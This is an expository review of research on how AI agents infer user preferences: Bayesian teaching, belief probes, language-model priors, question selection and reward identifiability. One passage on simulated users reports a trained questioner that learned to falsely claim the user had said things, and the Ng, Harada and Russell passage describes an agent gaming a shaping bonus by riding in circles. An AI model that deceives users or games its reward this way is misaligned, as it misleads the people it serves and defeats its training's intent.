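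Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian Assistant works this way, starting with equal probabilities for all 624 user types. The simulated users never make mistakes, so the likelihood is 1 for types that would have made the observed choice and 0 for the others, which are eliminated. Users choose among three flights in each round, so a round can at best split the remaining types into equal thirds, and an average of at least two or three types are left after five rounds. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

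These figures are slightly below the highest possible, although the researchers treat them as an upper bound. The task gives credit only for naming the user's favourite flight. In the example, the in-between flight is neither type's favourite, so an assistant that maximised its chance of a match would never recommend it.

### How untrained models did

The table shows accuracy on the new flights, in percent. Most of the language models learned little or nothing after the first round.

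| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

For the human comparison, 720 people each acted as the assistant for one of 48 simulated users. They improved more than most of the models but remained far behind the Bayesian Assistant. When several explanations fitted the user's choices, participants tended to fall back on a simple rule, such as picking the cheapest flight.

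Qiu and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 2 9B's recommendations by asking it to reason step by step, giving it the features as plain numbers, and extending the task to 30 rounds. None of these changes made much difference.

Gemma struggled partly because it had trouble using what it had inferred about the user. The researchers asked it to rate the user's preferences, then had a program choose flights based on those ratings. The program's choices were 48% accurate, compared with 37% for Gemma's own recommendations. When the researchers added the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user to the prompt, the program's accuracy rose to 62%, but the accuracy of Gemma's own recommendations barely changed, at 38%.

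*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. It described four types of film viewer to seven language models, then showed them up to 50 ratings by one viewer, with the film titles hidden. Larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type. On a scale where 0 is an exact match with the Bayesian answer and 100 is no overlap, the distance fell from 61 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 45 for one with 70 billion. But when the models predicted how the viewer would rate a new film, the distance rose from 28 to 53. Some distance is expected because the Bayesian calculation had somewhat more information than the models, but this doesn't explain why the distance for rating predictions grew with model size.

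All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what current models can do. Llama 3 70B's 13-point improvement over five rounds suggests that some untrained models can learn from a user's choices.

### Two training signals

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. Each model learned to produce the assistant's recommendation in every round. The researchers compared two kinds of recommendation.

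In oracle teaching, the assistant in the training conversations always recommends the flight the user then chooses. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the Bayesian Assistant's best guess based on the user's choices so far, which is wrong about 40% of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy after five rounds for the flight task and two tasks not used in training.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
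| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Oracle | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Oracle | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Oracle | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian | 68 | 59 | 69 |

On flights, Bayesian teaching beat oracle teaching by 13 to 15 points and taught the models to learn more from later rounds. Gemma improved by 19 points between the first round and the fifth after Bayesian teaching, compared with 11 after oracle teaching. A variant that also trained Gemma to state the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences reached 78%, close to the Bayesian Assistant's 81%.

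### Why imperfect guesses can teach more

A model can learn more from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong, than from oracle teaching, which shows it the user's true choice. That choice depends on the user's preference weights, which the model can't see. Suppose several training users have made the same choices so far and, given those choices, each has a 73% chance of being thrifty. Some of them will take the cheap flight next and others the fast one, so oracle teaching shows the model different answers to the same evidence. The Bayesian Assistant always makes the same recommendation from the same evidence, so the model can learn the connection between them more easily.

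With unlimited data, oracle teaching should work too, because the model could learn how often each choice follows a given history. So Bayesian teaching probably does better partly because its examples are less noisy, which matters when data is limited. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Further experiments ruled out two simpler explanations for why the Bayesian Assistant was a better teacher than the oracle. The first was that wrong answers of any kind prevent overfitting, but Gemma reached only 45% when random wrong flights replaced 40% of the oracle's answers. The second was that the Bayesian Assistant started with the correct prior, because all types of simulated user were equally common. But the trained model still reached 71% when the teacher started with Gemma's own assumptions about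 travellers, and 66% when it started with the opposite assumptions. Both results were better than oracle teaching.

### Transfer to hotels and web shopping

The flight test used the same 624 simulated users as training, but with different flights. The other tasks are therefore better evidence that the models learned a general way to infer preferences.

The hotel task differs from the flight task mainly in its features. The web shopping task differs much more from the flight task used in training. It uses real products with long descriptions, and each user wants certain attributes, such as a shirt being machine washable and size XL. Qiu and colleagues could not build a Bayesian Assistant for this task because there are too many possible preferences to list. Models trained on flights still improved considerably, although models trained directly on shopping did better, at 81% to 84%.

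Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format, because the hotel and shopping prompts use almost the same wording as the flight prompts. But oracle teaching used that wording too, so familiarity can't explain the further 9 to 13 points that Bayesian teaching added on hotels. On web shopping, Bayesian teaching added a further 12 points for Gemma and 7 for Llama. Qwen's 3-point gain was not statistically significant.

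The skill of inferring preferences transferred. An assistant trained this way should learn more from our traveller's first few hotel choices, but it doesn't learn from that training what three flight choices imply about the first hotel choice.

### Whether the trained model holds and uses beliefs

A model could match the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without representing the user's preferences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) argues from models' outputs that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Qiu and colleagues' trained models, mainly the versions of Gemma 2 9B.

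After Bayesian teaching, Gemma made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% after oracle teaching. When it disagreed, it also stayed closer to the Bayesian Assistant's ranking. It gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% after oracle teaching.

The researchers then looked for beliefs in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about each feature after four rounds. The average KL divergence between the predicted and actual beliefs was 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. Treating all five possible weights as equally likely would give 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes began to work between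 layers 15 and 25 of the network's 42.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues edited the activations. For each feature, they averaged the activations from the 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant assigned the highest probability to a particular preference, such as one for long flights. They then blended this average into the activations from other conversations. If a model relies on the belief, its recommendation should change exactly when the same edit to the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs would change that assistant's recommendation.

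Each model's score was its average success on these two groups, so a model that never changed its recommendation would get 0.5. Gemma scored 0.77 after Bayesian teaching but only 0.52 after oracle teaching. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect, so the edit's content caused the change. The edit had to cover several layers and many words to work, which suggests that the belief is not stored in one place in the network.

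The researchers tested whether the oracle-taught model performed worse because its beliefs were less accurate or because it used them less well. They fed each model's decoded beliefs into the expected-utility calculation. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 69% to 78% for the oracle-taught model, but only from 84% to 86% for the model with Bayesian teaching. The oracle-taught model therefore had somewhat worse beliefs than the model with Bayesian teaching, and it also did not make full use of them. After Bayesian teaching, inaccurate beliefs seem to account for most of the remaining disagreement with the Bayesian Assistant.

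Swapping beliefs between the models supports this. Edits built from the Bayesian-taught model's activations raised the oracle-taught model's score from 0.52 to 0.61. The reverse edits lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 0.77 to 0.61, though some of that drop could come from differences in how the two models encode the same belief.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the model updates its beliefs after each round, as in the formula above, by blocking some of the connections between parts of the conversation. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the model could only pass information forward from one round to the next, but only to 68% when it could instead use all the earlier choices at the end. The model seems to combine the choices when it makes a recommendation, which in principle gives the same answer as updating after each one.

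The trained models gave their recommended flights higher probabilities than the Bayesian Assistant did. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma gave its choice an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the Bayesian Assistant. Gemma's average is close to its 76% accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' test, so it isn't necessarily overconfident. The Bayesian Assistant was right 81% of the time, and its 0.46 depends on how the researchers converted expected utilities into probabilities. The oracle-taught version of Gemma looks more overconfident, with an average probability of 0.72 and an accuracy of 61%.

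The evidence that a model holds beliefs about the user that affect its recommendations is strongest for Gemma. The edits had a smaller effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen, although both models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant more often after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. These results all come from the flight task, so they don't show whether the models form similar beliefs about hotels or shopping.

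### Real travellers

Qiu and colleagues gave the trained models a harder test with 500 real people. Each person first rated how much they cared about the four features, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to be consistent.

All the models, including the Bayesian Assistant, were much less accurate with real people than with simulated users. The trained models improved over the rounds, and Bayesian teaching consistently beat oracle teaching. But the untrained models did well with real people in the early rounds, so Bayesian teaching beat them only for some model families. Its advantage over untrained Gemma was larger among the 40% of people whose choices matched their stated preferences in at least four rounds.

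The models trained with Bayesian teaching also did better than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single inconsistent choice can permanently rule out the user's true type. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the Bayesian Assistant with simulated users. Its accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's earlier choices was random, and to 42% when three were. In the two-type example, by contrast, an unusual choice lowers the probability of the true type, but later choices can raise it again. A Bayesian Assistant that allowed for mistakes in this way would be a fairer comparison for the trained models.

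### Known features and fixed preferences

Some of the apparent mistakes may be preferences that the task cannot express. The Bayesian Assistant is programmed with the four features that matter and the rule that users add them up. None of its 624 user types matches someone who wants a particular airline, or someone who takes the cheapest flight unless it lasts more than ten hours. Adding features helps only with the airline preference, and it quickly increases the number of types, to 390,624 with eight features. Qiu and colleagues tested the trained models on flights with up to eight features, including new ones such as the number of bags, and Bayesian teaching still beat oracle teaching.

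The task also assumes that preferences stay fixed, and the model's prompt states this. The Bayesian Assistant therefore gives the first choice the same weight as the fifth. If a user got a pay rise after the third round and started to prefer faster flights, the earlier choices would still count in full. An agent that expects such changes would have to give older choices less weight.

Finally, the assistant has to learn from whatever flights come up. Under its instructions, it must use its best judgment and may not say that it needs more information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops this restriction in a version of the task with eight features. There, the agent sees five earlier choices and can then ask the user questions before it recommends a flight.

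## Making a first guess and choosing which questions to ask

Before a user has made any choices, an agent's predictions depend entirely on its prior. An agent can fit a prior to earlier users' choices in the same task, but a newly launched service has no earlier users. Its agent could treat all tastes as equally likely, as Qiu and colleagues' Bayesian Assistant does, but that ignores common knowledge, such as most people's preference for lower prices.

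### Turning a language model's guesses into a prior

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model as the source of that common knowledge. The model is given a description of the task and any known facts about the user, then asked how the user would trade one thing for another. For a Swiss travel survey, the model estimates how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and how much more they would pay for the train than for another form of transport that took the same time.

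The method then converts these amounts into the coefficients of a choice model called multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options:

P(user chooses option j) = exp(β · xⱼ) / Σₗ exp(β · xₗ)

Here xⱼ lists the attributes of option j, such as its price and duration, and β lists the user's coefficients, one per attribute. The product β · xⱼ is a weighted sum, as in the flight task. Coefficients have no natural units, so a language model has little basis for guessing them directly. But it can reason about how much money an hour is worth.

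The conversion fixes the price coefficient so that a price rise of one standard deviation lowers an option's score by 1. The stated amounts then determine the other coefficients. Suppose flight prices have a standard deviation of $100, and the model estimates that our traveller would pay $40 to save an hour. Each extra $100 lowers a flight's score by 1, so each extra hour lowers it by 0.4. A flight that is $200 cheaper but two hours longer scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 higher than the alternative, which corresponds to a 77% chance that the traveller chooses it.

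The prior is a bell-shaped distribution centred on these coefficients, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Bayes' rule updates it as the user makes choices. The researchers set the width themselves because the language model's ranges were far too narrow. When they asked it for a plausible range for each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before choices updated the resulting prior as fast as they updated the researchers' own. They also tried asking the model eight times and setting the width from the spread of its answers. This made the first predictions more accurate, but the prior was too narrow for real choices to change it much.

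### Results on seven datasets

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method with the open model Qwen3-32B, using real people's answers to six surveys and entries from one set of travel diaries. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly for 100 test users per dataset, before the method had received any choices by that user. The uninformed prior is centred on zero for every coefficient. The population prior uses facts about the user and the choices of at least several hundred other people.

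| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Language model, task only | Language model, task and user facts | Population prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
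| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

When the language model was given facts about the user, its prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed prior. The largest gains are inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on both travel datasets. On London trips, the language model's prior beat random guessing by 37 points. It was also up to 18 points more accurate than the same model's direct predictions of users' choices, and never significantly less accurate.

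Giving the model facts about the user did not reliably improve accuracy. On four datasets, accuracy was higher when the model was given only the task, though the difference was statistically significant only for credit cards. Without those facts, every user gets the same prior. This means that much of the language model's contribution is a guess at the population average.

### What the prior is worth in surveyed users

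Arcanjo and colleagues asked how many people a company would have to survey to do as well as the language model's prior. They fitted population priors to surveys of increasing size, starting with two people, and found the size at which the survey-based prior outperformed the language model's.

The answer depends on the performance measure. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the option the user chose, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. By log-loss, the language model's prior was worth between about 6 surveyed users (cars in China) and 38 (beer). By accuracy, it was worth about 65 on beer, with a wide margin of error, but at most about 6 on every other dataset.

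Even these small numbers can overstate how well the method works. For cars in China, its log-loss was slightly worse than the uninformed prior's. It was still rated as equivalent to survey data from about six users, because priors fitted to data from fewer users were badly overconfident.

The language model's prior helps only with a deployment's first users, because a survey can measure the average preferences that the model has to guess. Averages from 25 or more surveyed users matched or beat the prior's log-loss on every dataset. A new service that records its customers' choices would therefore soon have better estimates than the prior. The prior's advantage also fades as the agent observes each user's choices. On the London trips, electric cars and beer datasets, one observed choice removed its accuracy lead over the uninformed prior.

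### Measuring what an answer would reveal

An agent can also ask questions instead of waiting for choices. To compare possible questions, it can calculate each one's information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a user is equally likely to be thrifty or hurried, the entropy is 1 bit. Suppose 90% of thrifty travellers and 10% of hurried ones would say yes to "Would you accept a stop to save $100?" After a yes, the probability that the user is thrifty is 90%, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. After a no, the probability is 10% and the entropy is again 0.47. The question therefore yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In general:

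information gain = H(type) − Σ P(answer) H(type | answer), summed over the possible answers

Now suppose half of each type would say yes to "Do you prefer an aisle seat?" Either answer leaves the probabilities at 50–50, so the gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling, a simpler method that asks the question with the least predictable answer, ranks the two questions equally because each has a 50% chance of a yes.

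The gain also depends on what the agent already knows. If the user says yes to the first question, a second question that separates the types equally well adds only 0.21 bits.

Information gain doesn't reflect what the agent will do with the answer. If all the available flights cost the same, learning that the user is thrifty doesn't help the agent choose one, but if it has to pick a seat, it helps to know whether the user prefers the aisle. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) therefore choose questions by how much the answer should improve the result, minus a penalty for asking. They tested this with simulated users who asked ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as theirs but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

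A question can also help with later tasks. The method in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) estimates how useful an answer will be in future tasks, so an agent booking a hotel might ask which airplane seats the user prefers, because a flight is likely to follow.

### When asking made responses worse

Language models can ask questions without these methods, but asking does not reliably improve their responses. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models released up to mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It took problems from ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented users. The correct answer was the same for every user, but one might want it explained in plain language with reassurance, and another in technical detail.

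Each model responded under three conditions. In the baseline condition, it saw only the problem. In the discovery condition, its instructions were to find out the user's preferences first, in a conversation of up to five turns. In the oracle condition, it received the full list of preferences. GPT-4.1 then scored how well each response matched each preference, and the researchers averaged these scores, giving more weight to preferences that mattered more to the user. They reported discovery on a scale set by the other two conditions:

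100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

A model scores 0 if asking questions doesn't improve its response, and 100 if its response is as good as it would be if the model knew all the user's preferences. For example, if the response is rated 2.8 without asking, 4.8 with full knowledge of the preferences and 2.6 after asking, the model scores −10.

The paper states that 29% of attempts at personalization did worse than generic responses. This figure comes from the 61 of 210 combinations of model and task that had negative scores. Each score is an average over 1,000 cases, so 29% is not the share of individual conversations that went wrong. Six of the negative scores were less than one point below zero, but o3 scored −50 on a set of logic problems. The best score for any combination was only 40.

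Models asked an average of about 1.5 questions, although they could have asked more. Those that asked more tended to do better. But when Li and colleagues required a fixed number of questions, extra questions improved responses to social problems and worsened responses to mathematics and science problems.

Personalization also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems at baseline, 60.1% after asking questions and 61.8% when given the preferences. Since there was no conversation when the preferences were given, most of the drop seems to come from trying to satisfy them while solving the problem.

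### How CAPE predicts what it never asked

Several of the same researchers then separated the questioning from the language model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation (CAPE). Because certain preferences tend to occur together, CAPE can use an answer about one to help predict others.

CAPE first learns these correlations offline, from the complete preference profiles of other users. Each problem has a list of 15 criteria, such as conversational tone or formal definitions. For each criterion, CAPE fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts how much a user wants it from how much they want the others. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters, compared with eight billion for the competing language models.

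When a new user arrives, CAPE asks about one criterion at a time. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or expresses no strong preference. After each answer, CAPE updates its predictions for all the other criteria and uses those predictions to choose the next question. After five answers, it predicts the full profile, including criteria it never asked about, and passes the profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

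The update is easiest to follow in an alternative version that sorts users into types. Suppose half of users are beginners and half are experts. Among beginners, 80% want worked examples and 80% want plain language. Among experts, 20% want each. If a new user says they want worked examples, the probability that they are a beginner rises from 50% to 80%. The probability that they want plain language therefore rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, even though the agent didn't ask about it.

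The regression version predicted preferences better, so Bose and colleagues used it for their main results. It uses regressions on the answers so far instead of hidden types. A question's information gain is how much the question should reduce the variance of the predictions for the other criteria.

In one of the paper's examples, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about conversational tone. It then asks the user who rates it 5 about humour, and the user who rates it 1 about formal definitions.

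### What five questions added

The tests used four of PrefDisco's benchmarks and a similar scale, on which a generic response scores 0 and a response written with the user's true preferences scores 100. The reinforcement learning baseline is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned to ask questions by trial and error, and the prompted model is the same Llama without that training. CAPE and both Llama models asked five questions each. The population average method asks no questions and assumes every user has the average preferences.

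| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored 80.8%, against 75.5% for the population average and 68.5% for reinforcement learning. Bose and colleagues emphasise the 12-point lead over reinforcement learning, but the population average is the stronger baseline, and it required no questions. CAPE led it by 4 to 6 points in each domain, or about one point for every question the user had to answer. Most of the improvement over a generic response came from knowing what people usually want.

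The same comparison weakens the paper's claim about efficiency. On social reasoning and common sense, reinforcement learning did worse with 15 questions than CAPE did with one. But with five questions, reinforcement learning was also well behind the population average in both domains.

Reinforcement learning had a harder problem than CAPE because it received only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which of the five questions had helped. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. CAPE learned from complete profiles, which give the right answer for every criterion. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of training signal more than two ways of choosing questions. The paper suggests a closer comparison for future work, which would give reinforcement learning CAPE's model of preferences and reward it for each informative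 question.

### Adaptive questions and learned correlations

To measure adaptivity, the researchers looked at pairs of users who had the same history and then answered the same question differently. CAPE asked these users different follow-up questions in 39% to 62% of cases, depending on the domain, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning. On mathematics, reinforcement learning asked everyone the same five questions, yet this was the only domain where it beat the population average.

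Changing questions frequently is not useful in itself. CollabLLM, a language model trained to be generally interactive, adapted its questions in 28% to 44% of cases, but its responses scored only 20% to 26%. Its follow-up questions covered generic topics, such as the user's background, instead of the preferences that earlier answers suggested.

Ablations show that CAPE's learned correlations matter more than its adaptive choice of questions. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions CAPE asked. When they kept the correlations but chose questions at random, five answers closed 21% of the gap between the population average and perfect knowledge. Adaptive selection closed 24%, which saved the user about one question.

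Even this small benefit is uncertain. On the judge's original five-point scale, the best adaptive strategy beat random selection by only 0.01 points in each domain, no more than the variation between trials. Information gain was the chosen strategy in only one of the four domains, and the others used uncertainty sampling or a randomised version of it. According to the paper, which question comes first matters less because any answer improves the predictions for all the other criteria. Careful selection may matter more when the list is longer or the agent can ask only one or two questions.

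### Preferences outside the list

CAPE can ask only about criteria on its list, which the researchers narrowed for the test. They removed criteria that appeared in at least 10% of the tasks, to focus on preferences specific to each task, and criteria that fewer than three users cared about. A real agent would probably ask first about common preferences, such as how much detail to give, because the answers apply to many tasks. Removing these preferences probably also hurt the reinforcement learning method, which had learned fixed sequences of questions and did better in the two domains where more criteria recurred.

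Some systems can extend the list during a conversation. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) built an investment adviser that proposes new dimensions of preference, then asks questions to estimate how much each one matters. They measured regret, which is how much less the recommended portfolio was worth to the investor than the best available one. For a simulated investor who cared about sustainability, a version that could add dimensions removed about 24% of its initial regret per question up to the point where it made its best recommendation, compared with about 1% for a version that couldn't.

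A longer list of questions doesn't help if the user has no opinion yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a study in which 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. They could state one 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The best kind of question may also change as a conversation goes on. In a user study in *When and How to Ask* (2026), people preferred questions about attributes early on and questions about particular items later.

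### Simulated users and stereotypes

CAPE's users are language models that follow a written profile and offer no information unless asked. Like Singh and colleagues' simulated users, they are probably more consistent than real people, and they recognise a preference whenever the agent names it. A simulator that is too agreeable can also hide mistakes. In a variant of the reinforcement learning baseline where the simulated user elaborated on its answers, the model learned to begin questions with "You mentioned" followed by something the user had never said, and the simulated user accepted the false claim.

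The more serious problem is that language models wrote the profiles, as they did FSPO's training data, so the correlations CAPE learned may reflect what those models assume about people. For example, one PrefDisco user is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who grows herbs on her balcony, and her profile gives her a strong preference for gardening analogies when she asks for help with a percentages problem. PrefDisco's human check does not show whether real gardeners would want such analogies, because the three annotators judged only whether criteria were relevant to a task. The test also held out problems but not users, so the same invented users may have appeared in both training and testing.

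Correlations taken from real people can still act as stereotypes. In the example with beginners and experts, 32% of those who want worked examples do not want plain language, but the agent would give it to them anyway. These mistakes would be hard to notice because the agent never asked those users whether they wanted plain language. Facts about a person can mislead in the same way. In Arcanjo and colleagues' credit card test, telling the language model a customer's age, gender and income lowered its accuracy by about three points.

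Tiwari and colleagues make their system's assumptions about users visible to developers. The system extracts rules from a survey of investors, such as a link between owning cryptocurrency and tolerating risk. A developer can then accept, edit or drop each rule before it influences a conversation. Developers can catch implausible rules this way, but a rule that is true of most people in a group will still be wrong for some of them. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users which preferences the system has inferred and letting them correct mistakes.

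## When preferences shown in one task determine choices in another

An agent that can't ask the user about a new task has to rely on what the user did in an old one. Actions don't carry over, since an agent booking a hotel can't select the 6 p.m. flight to Lisbon that the user always picks. The reason for the choice might carry over if the agent can state it in terms that apply to both tasks, such as price or time.

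The usual way to do this is with a weighted sum, as in the flight task, where φ(a) lists the features of action a's outcome and w the user's weights:

U(a) = w · φ(a)

An action's score depends only on its outcome, so an agent can use the same weights to score a flight, a train or a hotel. To predict choices in one task from another this way, the agent must assume that both tasks share the features that matter, that the user weighs those features the same way in both, and that the evidence reveals the weights. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the other two are true.

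### Whether the tasks share features

In Qiu and colleagues' study, price was the only feature that flights and hotels shared, so a user's flight choices couldn't show how much they would mind a hotel far from downtown.

Broader features apply to more tasks. "Inconvenience" covers a stop on a flight, a change of trains and a remote hotel, but the agent has to know how inconvenient each one is. A stop may add two hours to a trip and a change of trains ten minutes, so an agent that learns from flights and counts each as one connection will penalize the change of trains far too heavily. Counting lost time would fix this if the user dislikes waiting, but not if they worry about missing the connection, so choosing the features already involves guessing why the user chose as they did.

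### Two travellers who choose the same flights

Suppose price and connections are the only features, and a change of trains bothers people as much as a stop on a flight. One traveller cares only about price, so an option loses 1 point per $100, while another cares only about connections, so an option loses 1 point per stop or change. In every pair of flights the agent has seen, one flight is $100 cheaper and has one fewer stop. That flight scores 1 point higher for both travellers, so under the Bradley–Terry model each chooses it 73% of the time.

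The agent now has to book a train. One train is direct, and the other is $100 cheaper but needs two changes. For the price traveller, the cheaper train scores 1 point higher than the direct one, and this traveller would take it 73% of the time. For the stops traveller, it scores 2 points lower, and this traveller would take it 12% of the time.

More flight choices of the same kind can't show which traveller the agent is serving. Both travellers are equally likely to make each choice, so a 50–50 prior is still 50–50 after a thousand choices. If p is a user's penalty per $100 and s is the penalty per stop, the agent can learn only p + s from the flight choices, but the train choice depends on p − 2s. Bayesian teaching can train a model to infer preferences better from choices, but it can't add information that the choices don't contain.

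*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible users would produce the same records but want different actions, any method that uses only those records is wrong at least half the time for one of them. The method's chances of picking each action add up to at most 1, so they can't both exceed one half. A good prior still helps on average. If 80% of travellers with the same history care about price, always booking the cheaper train suits them but is wrong every time for the other 20%.

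The tie is exact here because price and stops always differ by the same amounts. If one pair of flights instead differed by $300 and one stop, and a second by $100 and two stops, the price traveller would take the cheaper flight 95% of the time in the first pair and 73% in the second. The stops traveller would take it 73% and 88% of the time. A long record could reveal this difference, but it would distinguish the travellers only if people make mistakes in the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Travellers who never make mistakes would still choose identically.

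### A choice that separates them

To tell the two travellers apart, the agent needs to see a choice in which price and stops conflict, such as a one-stop flight that costs $100 less than a direct one. The price traveller takes the one-stop flight 73% of the time and the stops traveller takes it 27% of the time. If the user takes it, the probability that they are the price traveller rises from 50% to 73%. After three such choices, it is 95%.

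Most people care about both features, so the size of the trade-off matters too. Suppose a user would pay up to $70 to avoid each stop or change. They accept the one-stop flight because it saves $100, but reject the cheaper train because it saves only $50 per change. An agent that had seen only the flight choice might conclude that this user puts price first and book the cheaper train. A more useful flight choice would offer the same trade-off as the train, a saving of $50 for one extra stop.

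Some systems deliberately create such choices. *CRED* (2026) designs environments in which a robot's possible routes force a trade-off between features. In a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task, it recovered the intended feature weights more accurately than two other methods in nearly all comparisons.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Tasks with several steps leave more room for error, because a reward can come at any step. Researchers describe such a task as an environment of states, actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function scores each step, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour.

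Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a large family of them. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose γ is 1 and the potentials are 0 for home, 3 for Paris and 5 for Rome. Going to Rome through Paris adds 3 and then 2, and going direct adds 5. Every route from home to Rome gains the same 5 points, so the best route doesn't change.

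Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe unless one assumes more about the environment. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a learning agent steering a bicycle received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Klassen adds that when γ is 1, the task must be certain to end whatever the agent does.

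The theorem means that an agent inferring rewards can't tell from behaviour whether the user's reward includes such potentials. This is harmless as long as the extra points depend on where each step starts and ends, but it can do harm if the agent stores them with actions. Suppose the 9 o'clock train always went to Paris, so the agent credits that train with 3 extra points. The timetable changes and the train now goes to Lille, whose potential is 0. The agent still credits the train with 3 points, and the onward leg from Lille to Rome adds 5. The route through Lille therefore gains 8 points while every other route gains 5, so the agent may choose it for no good reason.

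### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of evidence leave undetermined about preferences. Its results assume a finite environment, unlimited data and people whose choices exactly match the learning method's model of them. The table gives four of these results for a single environment.

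| Evidence | What stays undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with mistakes of a known pattern | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that can't be reached |
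| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |

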